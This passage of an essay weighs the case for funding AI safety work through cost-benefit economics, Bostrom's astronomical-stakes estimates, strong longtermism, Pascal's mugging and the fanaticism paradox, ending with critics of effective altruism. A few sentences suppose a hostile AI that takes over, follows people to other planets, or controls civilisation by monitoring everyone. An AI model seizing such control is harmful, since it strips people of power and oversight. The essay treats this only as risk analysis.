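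The growth should also make people consider related problems more seriously. 80,000 Hours suggests that the right person could do even more good on "weirder" issues, such as the moral status of digital minds, which only a handful of people study. Another is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose power through economic and military competition even though each AI system does what its user wants. But a problem may be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on it. According to the guide, there are no convincing proposals yet for preventing gradual disempowerment, and the largest and most neglected problems tend to be less solvable.

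### Choosing a research problem within AI safety

Once someone has chosen to work on AI safety, scale is usually less helpful for choosing between projects, because much of the work is meant to reduce the same risk. Interpretability researchers study how AI systems work internally, while others design tests for dangerous behaviour or work on regulation. These projects can still differ greatly in how likely they are to succeed, how many people already work on them and how good a particular person would be at them.

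Suppose one research agenda addresses 40% of the risk and another addresses 20%, and the two are equally tractable and equally crowded. A researcher who would be five times as productive on the second should choose it, even though it addresses less of the risk, because 20 × 5 is more than 40 × 1. 80,000 Hours similarly advises people choosing careers that an excellent opportunity on a second-tier problem is better than a mediocre one on a top problem. For example, it would not want a great economist to retrain as a biologist.

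A project that would help only with today's AI systems may do little to reduce the risk of extinction, however tractable it is. For example, developers train many models on people's ratings of their answers, and improving this method makes current products better behaved. But 80,000 Hours warns that the method may stop working once AI produces work too advanced for people to judge. A researcher concerned about extinction should therefore ask whether a method would still work on the systems that could cause it.

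Personal fit is also hard to predict. As a mathematics undergraduate, Neel Nanda expected to go into finance or take a master's degree. He tried several internships before joining Google DeepMind, where he now leads an interpretability team. He was sceptical of longtermism, the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority, but decided that AI was a real danger to people alive today.

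### Counting only people alive today

Economists can make a similar case with the methods governments use to value safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. The comparison shows how much a country has been willing to give up in response to such a risk, but not whether that was the right amount.

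Jones's second argument uses the value that US policymakers place on a life, around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, this comes to $5,000 per person a year, or about 5% of GDP. Jones says spending on this scale could be justified, depending on how effective it is. He also built an economic model in which spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile for most of the scenarios and assumptions he considered, even with no value placed on future generations.

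In the simple calculation, the amount worth spending is proportional to the risk that the money removes. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, removing it is worth $500 per person a year, or about half a percent of GDP. The same is true if the risk is 1% but the spending removes only a tenth of it. The model's results also vary a lot with its assumptions. According to investment writer Klement's summary in *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, the best level of spending is 8.3% of GDP if the risk is half as large as in the main case, 5.9% if the measures remove a fifth of the risk rather than half, and 29.5% if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren.

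These differences matter more for deciding how much to spend than for deciding whether to increase spending. One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion, while 80,000 Hours uses $1 billion a year as a high estimate of global spending on AI alignment and control. Even if Jones's 1% were a hundred times too high, it would support spending $3 billion. But this assumes that money can meaningfully reduce the risk, and a field with so few researchers might struggle to use $300 billion well.

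Shulman and Thornley, in a chapter for the collection *Essays on Longtermism*, apply standard cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They conclude that governments should spend much more on preventing such catastrophes, whatever they think about the distant future. Suppose a programme lowered the chance of everyone dying by a tenth of a percentage point. It would save 340,000 American lives in expectation, worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million each. A programme a thousand times less effective would still be worth $3.4 billion. The conclusion therefore requires some evidence that the programme reduces the probability of catastrophe, even if that probability is already low.

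Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument for a political reason. An argument based on all future lives would imply that governments should reduce existential risk even if the present generation had to make extreme sacrifices, which Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government cannot accept. Cost-benefit analysis limits those sacrifices to what the benefits to citizens can justify. It also gives much less special weight to extinction, so that a 1% chance that everyone dies is no worse than a 2% chance that half of humanity dies. This agrees with how most of the British and American participants answered in the original version of the extinction experiment.

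### Why people who share the norm choose different causes

Effective altruists still work on causes other than AI. Zach Robinson wrote in 2024 that AI safety gets the most attention when the Centre for Effective Altruism prioritises between causes, and that he expected this to continue. At the Centre's main conferences in 2023, a third of the main-stage content was about general topics such as how to choose a cause. Of the rest, 64% was about existential risk, 21% about global health and development, and 15% about animal welfare. But according to the Centre, more than 60% of the grant money from organisations associated with the movement between 2012 and 2023 went to global health and development.

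The two figures are consistent. Proven health programmes can use large sums at once, while a few hundred AI safety researchers could not have spent as much. Most of the grant period also came before AI's recent rapid progress. Attention is not an independent measure of which cause is best. Robinson said the Centre partly defers to highly engaged effective altruists, and worried that this could create an echo chamber because surveys that favour existential risk influence who is invited to later meetings, where organisers survey people again.

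Some of the disagreement comes from the inputs to the calculation. A donor who doubts that research can lower the risk from AI by even a hundredth of a percentage point may reasonably prefer to buy malaria treatments, and one who gives great weight to animals may prefer to campaign against cages. People also change their minds. Robinson once saw AI safety as "a delusion of privileged tech bros", but came to take it seriously after many hours of discussion with people who shared his principles. In a 2019 survey of effective altruists, 42% had changed the cause they considered most important since joining the movement.

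## Do arguments from astronomical stakes hold up?

The case for AI safety that counts only people alive today requires a noticeable reduction in the risk of catastrophe. An older and more ambitious argument requires a much smaller one, because it also counts everyone who might ever live. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. With about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros) and ten billion people around each, it could hold 10²³ people. Every second of delay in settling it would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives.

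Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, although this looks like a reason to develop technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a ten-million-year delay would waste at most about 1% of the time available. Lowering the chance of never settling space by one percentage point is worth at least as much as avoiding that delay. The delays that people can realistically affect last only years or decades.

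Bostrom made a more cautious calculation in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there is room for about 10¹⁶ more lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, or 100 million.

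Bostrom raised his estimate to 10⁵² lives by including space settlement and minds that run on computers. He gave this figure only a 1% chance of being right and multiplied the result by a risk reduction of one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point. The product is 10³⁰ lives. He put it at a hundred billion times a billion, or 10²⁰, which is too low by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't change his conclusion, because with stakes this large almost any reduction in risk would be worth enough lives to support it.

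These calculations assume that the value of lives adds up, that it does not matter when people live, and that creating a happy person is as good as saving one. Many people reject the last assumption. Bostrom wrote that if only people who exist or will exist anyway matter, extinction is a disaster on a similar scale to world poverty and disease, and preventing it does not automatically come first. He added that if people alive today have even a 1% chance of living long enough to enjoy a vastly better future, anyone who holds this view has a reason to want technology to arrive quickly, and must weigh that against safety.

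### Strong longtermism

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) used this reasoning to compare ways to spend money. Strong longtermism is the view that our effect on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. The latest version of their argument is a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad.

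In the 2021 version, the benchmark is a charity that hands out mosquito nets and saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assumed at least a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. On these assumptions, the $1 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000, and each $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. The table shows what $100 achieves under three estimates of the expected number of future people.

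| Lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Mosquito nets (near-term benefit) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The smallest estimate leaves out space settlement and digital minds. On that estimate, only AI safety work is more cost-effective than the nets. It also has the weakest evidence of the options, since Greaves and MacAskill acknowledged that there is no hard quantitative evidence on its cost-effectiveness.

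### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies believing in God. Yudkowsky described a finite version in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people, a number far larger than the 3^^^3 in the dust-speck example. The threat is almost certainly a lie, but 3^^^^3 is so large that multiplying it by any ordinary tiny probability still gives an enormous number of expected deaths.

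Yudkowsky's difficulty was that, under a common formal rule for assigning probabilities, the stakes of a threat can grow much faster than its probability falls. The rule gives lower probabilities to hypotheses that take longer to describe, but a short description can specify a gigantic number. He wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no satisfactory explanation of why refusing was right.

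Some readers replied that paying might be as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them, so the two possibilities cancel. This reply works only if they cancel almost exactly, and another reader pointed out that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A different reader objected that anyone who pays will soon meet more muggers. That is a good practical reason to refuse, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the calculation.

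*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a version of the problem that involves no magic. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to the minuscule but realistic chance that an everyday act will change the future of humanity. If the future is valuable enough, someone can make this kind of case for almost anything.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the obvious response, refusing to give up a sure good for a minuscule chance of a greater one, means turning down at least one trade that looks good. In the paper's example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks good because it multiplies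 the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas proved that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- A reckless theory prefers an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain to any sure gain, however good. This is essentially fanaticism.
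- A timid theory sometimes rejects an arbitrarily large increase in a reward in order to avoid a tiny fall in its probability.
- An intransitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

The proof follows the devil's trades. If a theory is not timid, some larger reward always makes up for a slight fall in probability. A series of slight falls can bring the probability as close to zero as we like. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble must be better than the first, which makes the theory reckless.

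The usual way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value. But if the total value of all lives has a limit, the value of saving people today depends on how many good lives there have already been. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that avoiding fanaticism can make today's choices depend on events in ancient Egypt that nobody can now affect. This resembles Yudkowsky's complaint about taking the square root of the total number of lives saved. Wilkinson accepted fanaticism because he thought the alternatives were worse. In Harris's summary of the paper, a fanatic with £1,500 to donate would fund a project to simulate brains, which is probably physically impossible but has a higher expected value, instead of buying mosquito nets that will probably save a life.

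Recklessness has serious problems too. Beckstead and Thomas argued that it leads people to prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to every finite good, as in Pascal's wager. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responded to their paradox in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) by giving up the search for a theory that covers such cases. He argued that we can use decision theory where it works and drop it where it leads to paradox or bad results. This is reasonable for someone facing the devil, but a donor still needs to know whether decision theory works for AI safety.

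### How likely is one person to make the difference?

People who work on AI safety usually reply that their odds are far higher than the mugger's. Most of the estimates of AI risk in the previous section were between a fraction of a percent and tens of percent. But the chance of a disaster is different from the chance that one person prevents it. The second is the chance of disaster multiplied by the share of that risk the whole field could remove and by one person's share of the field's effect. If the risk is 10%, the field can remove a tenth of it, and 10,000 people contribute equally, each person has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the disaster.

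Greaves and MacAskill observed that people routinely act on odds like these. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody considers wearing a helmet or a seat belt fanatical. But donors face longer odds. If $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000, a $10,000 donation lowers it by one in ten billion, and Greaves and MacAskill admitted that few everyday decisions depend on so small a chance. They thought fanaticism was one of the most plausible reasons their argument might fail, but tentatively concluded that the argument holds.

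I think the collective odds matter more here than the individual ones.

If thousands of people each decline to join a field because they are individually unlikely to make a difference, nobody does the work that together would have cut the risk by a percentage point. By contrast, if a million people paid muggers, they would still almost certainly save nobody. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the deaths of 8 billion people is also worth 8,000 lives in expectation, so the case at those odds doesn't need astronomical stakes. The worry about fanaticism applies mainly to arguments like Bostrom's billionth of a billionth, where the expected value is large only because of the size of the future.

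### Does surviving this century secure the future?

Thorstad argued that Bostrom's calculation overstates the value of preventing extinction. It treats preventing extinction once as if that secured the whole future, but humanity could still die out in the next century or the one after. Thorstad used a simple model to show how much this later risk matters.

Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction r in every century, and each century it survives adds value v. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

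v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out because a higher risk gives us more to remove but also shortens the future we would save. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% gains 0.1v, a tenth of the value of one century, and so does cutting it from 1% to 0.9%. Even eliminating this century's risk gains only v. If each century is worth v more than the one before, the gain rises to fv/r, which is only 0.5v when the risk is 20% and we remove a tenth of it.

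This is awkward for anyone who argues both that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. The usual reply is that we live in an unusually dangerous period, and that the risk will fall sharply if we survive it. If the risk in every later century is r′, the value of getting through this one is v/r′, and the gain becomes

fr × v/r′ = fvr/r′.

The middle column of the table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%. The last column applies the model to Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸, with v set to the billion lives per century he assumed.

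| Risk in each later century | Gain from cutting 20% to 18% | Lives gained by a reduction of 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 50 |
| 1% | 2v | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 20v | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 200,000v | 100 million |

To arrive at Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives, the risk has to fall to one in ten million per century. It also has to fall soon. If the risk stays at 20% per century for ten more centuries before dropping to 0.1%, the gain shrinks from 20v to about 2v.

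Even getting the total risk of extinction down to 0.1% per century would mean removing nearly all the risk that humans have created, including risks from technologies that nobody has invented yet. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that humanity could expect to survive at least another 87,000 years if it faced only natural risks, which corresponds to a risk of at most about 0.1% per century.

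Advanced AI might do this if the main danger comes from a single transition. The first systems powerful enough to take over would have to remain safe as they built their successors. They would also have to help people develop defenses against engineered diseases and new weapons faster than others could develop the threats. For thousands of years, something would have to stop every reckless group from building a dangerous system. Spreading to other planets would help against asteroids and pandemics, but perhaps not against a hostile AI that could follow people there.

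Greaves and MacAskill describe how AI could make the future unusually stable. An AI that controlled civilisation could copy itself, monitor everyone and keep the same goals indefinitely. But an authoritarian leader could use the same abilities to entrench a terrible regime, so a low risk of extinction does not guarantee a good future. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) make a related criticism of maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. They argue that the rule assumes nearly all futures are either close to the best possible or close to worthless. If surviving societies could differ greatly in value, improving the future may matter as well as ensuring survival.

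### Estimates without evidence

In Thorstad's model, the value of the same project can vary by a factor of millions, depending on a risk that nobody can measure. The 2020 essay *Against longtermism* objected that "fiddling with the numbers" could let longtermists defeat the case for funding any charitable cause. Greaves and MacAskill had some sympathy with this worry. They calculated that AI safety would save only 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than mosquito nets, if there were only 10¹⁴ future people, the risk were 0.001% and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that risk. They considered this combination of assumptions unreasonable, but acknowledged that the question is contentious.

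Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had proposed a more systematic response in 2011. He argued that we should treat a rough estimate as one piece of evidence and combine it with a prior, meaning what we would expect of such a project before seeing the estimate. In the simplest version, both the prior and the estimate's error follow a bell curve. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation s, and the error has standard deviation e, the adjusted estimate is

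m + (estimate − m) × s²/(s² + e²).

Suppose a typical charity does 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1. A careful study estimates that one charity does 3 units, with an error of 1, and the adjusted figure is 2. A speculative calculation puts another charity at 1,000 units, with an error of 1,000. Its adjusted figure is about 1.001, so the charity with the modest estimate is the better choice. If the error grows in proportion to the estimate, a higher estimate can lead to a lower adjusted figure.

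The result depends heavily on the prior. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 practically rules out a charity that is 1,000 times better than average. If some projects are thousands of times better than others, the prior should have a much longer tail, and large estimates will shrink less. It is also unclear that a prior based on ordinary charities suits work on extinction, where much of the estimated value comes from the number of people affected. Still, Karnofsky's argument is a strong reason not to rank projects by multiplying guesses. It applies most strongly to the guess that is hardest to check, how much the work reduces the risk.

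Uncertainty can also strengthen these arguments. Bostrom pointed out that when an analysis finds a minute risk of disaster, the chance that the analysis is wrong may be much larger than the risk it found. Greaves and MacAskill argued that if nobody knows which projects would help, paying for research to find out could be very valuable. To reject their conclusion because of this ignorance, one has to be nearly certain that the research would find nothing.

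Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, a large funder that adopted a different safeguard. It divided its money among "worldviews", such as one that gives great weight to future generations, one that focuses on people alive today and one that gives great weight to animals. This prevents a single enormous estimate from determining how the whole budget is spent. Averaging the worldviews' estimates would not prevent that. Beckstead and Thomas argued that anyone who handles moral uncertainty by expected utility, and gives any credence to reckless theories, must act recklessly. The weakness of dividing the money is that no calculation settles how much each worldview should get.

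### Must we do what the numbers recommend?

Even if reducing existential risk does the most good, it does not follow that people are obliged to work on it. To support such an obligation, Greaves and MacAskill proposed that one ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifices are comparatively small and no serious moral constraint applies. They compared this to wartime, when people may have to give up luxuries and accept danger. Because of the last condition, the principle does not permit torturing or killing people for the sake of the far future.

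Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, rejected the broader principle that high stakes make constraints and personal freedoms insignificant. He also drew on the non-identity problem, which arises because large policies change who meets whom, and so who is born. People who live under a worse policy usually cannot complain that it harmed them, since they would not otherwise have existed. Greaves and MacAskill replied that this argument would also undermine the duty to fight climate change, which mostly threatens people not yet born. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* adds that good people want to act well, not just do their duty, so there can be decisive reasons to choose the best option even if nobody is obliged to.

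Other critics doubt that the calculation can include everything that matters. In a 2015 review of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, Amia Srinivasan asked how anyone would calculate the expected value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary. If nobody can put a number on reorganising society, a method that relies on numbers will tend to favour causes that leave society as it is. Effective altruists replied that their principles already support political change wherever it would do the most good. That is right in theory, but Srinivasan's question is harder to answer for AI than for mosquito nets, because someone willing to guess that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes has no obvious reason to refuse to guess about a revolution.

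Alice Crary went further in *Against "Effective Altruism"* (2021). She argued that there is no neutral standpoint from which to compare all goods, because recognising what matters in a situation takes moral sensitivity to its particulars. Inviting critics to add political change to the calculation therefore doesn't answer her, since she rejects the calculation itself. Her argument is a serious objection to the claim that size overrides every other consideration. It is a much weaker one to the more modest claim that saving more people is better than saving fewer, which a person can accept without measuring all goods on one scale.

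More recent critics object that following longtermism means neglecting a child who will die tonight of a preventable disease. Greaves and MacAskill accept that saving the child does a great deal of good, but claim that other options do far more. Any donor with limited money also leaves some children without help. But a donor who pays for mosquito nets can later find out whether fewer children died of malaria, while nobody alive today will learn whether a donation meant to help people 100,000 years from now did so.
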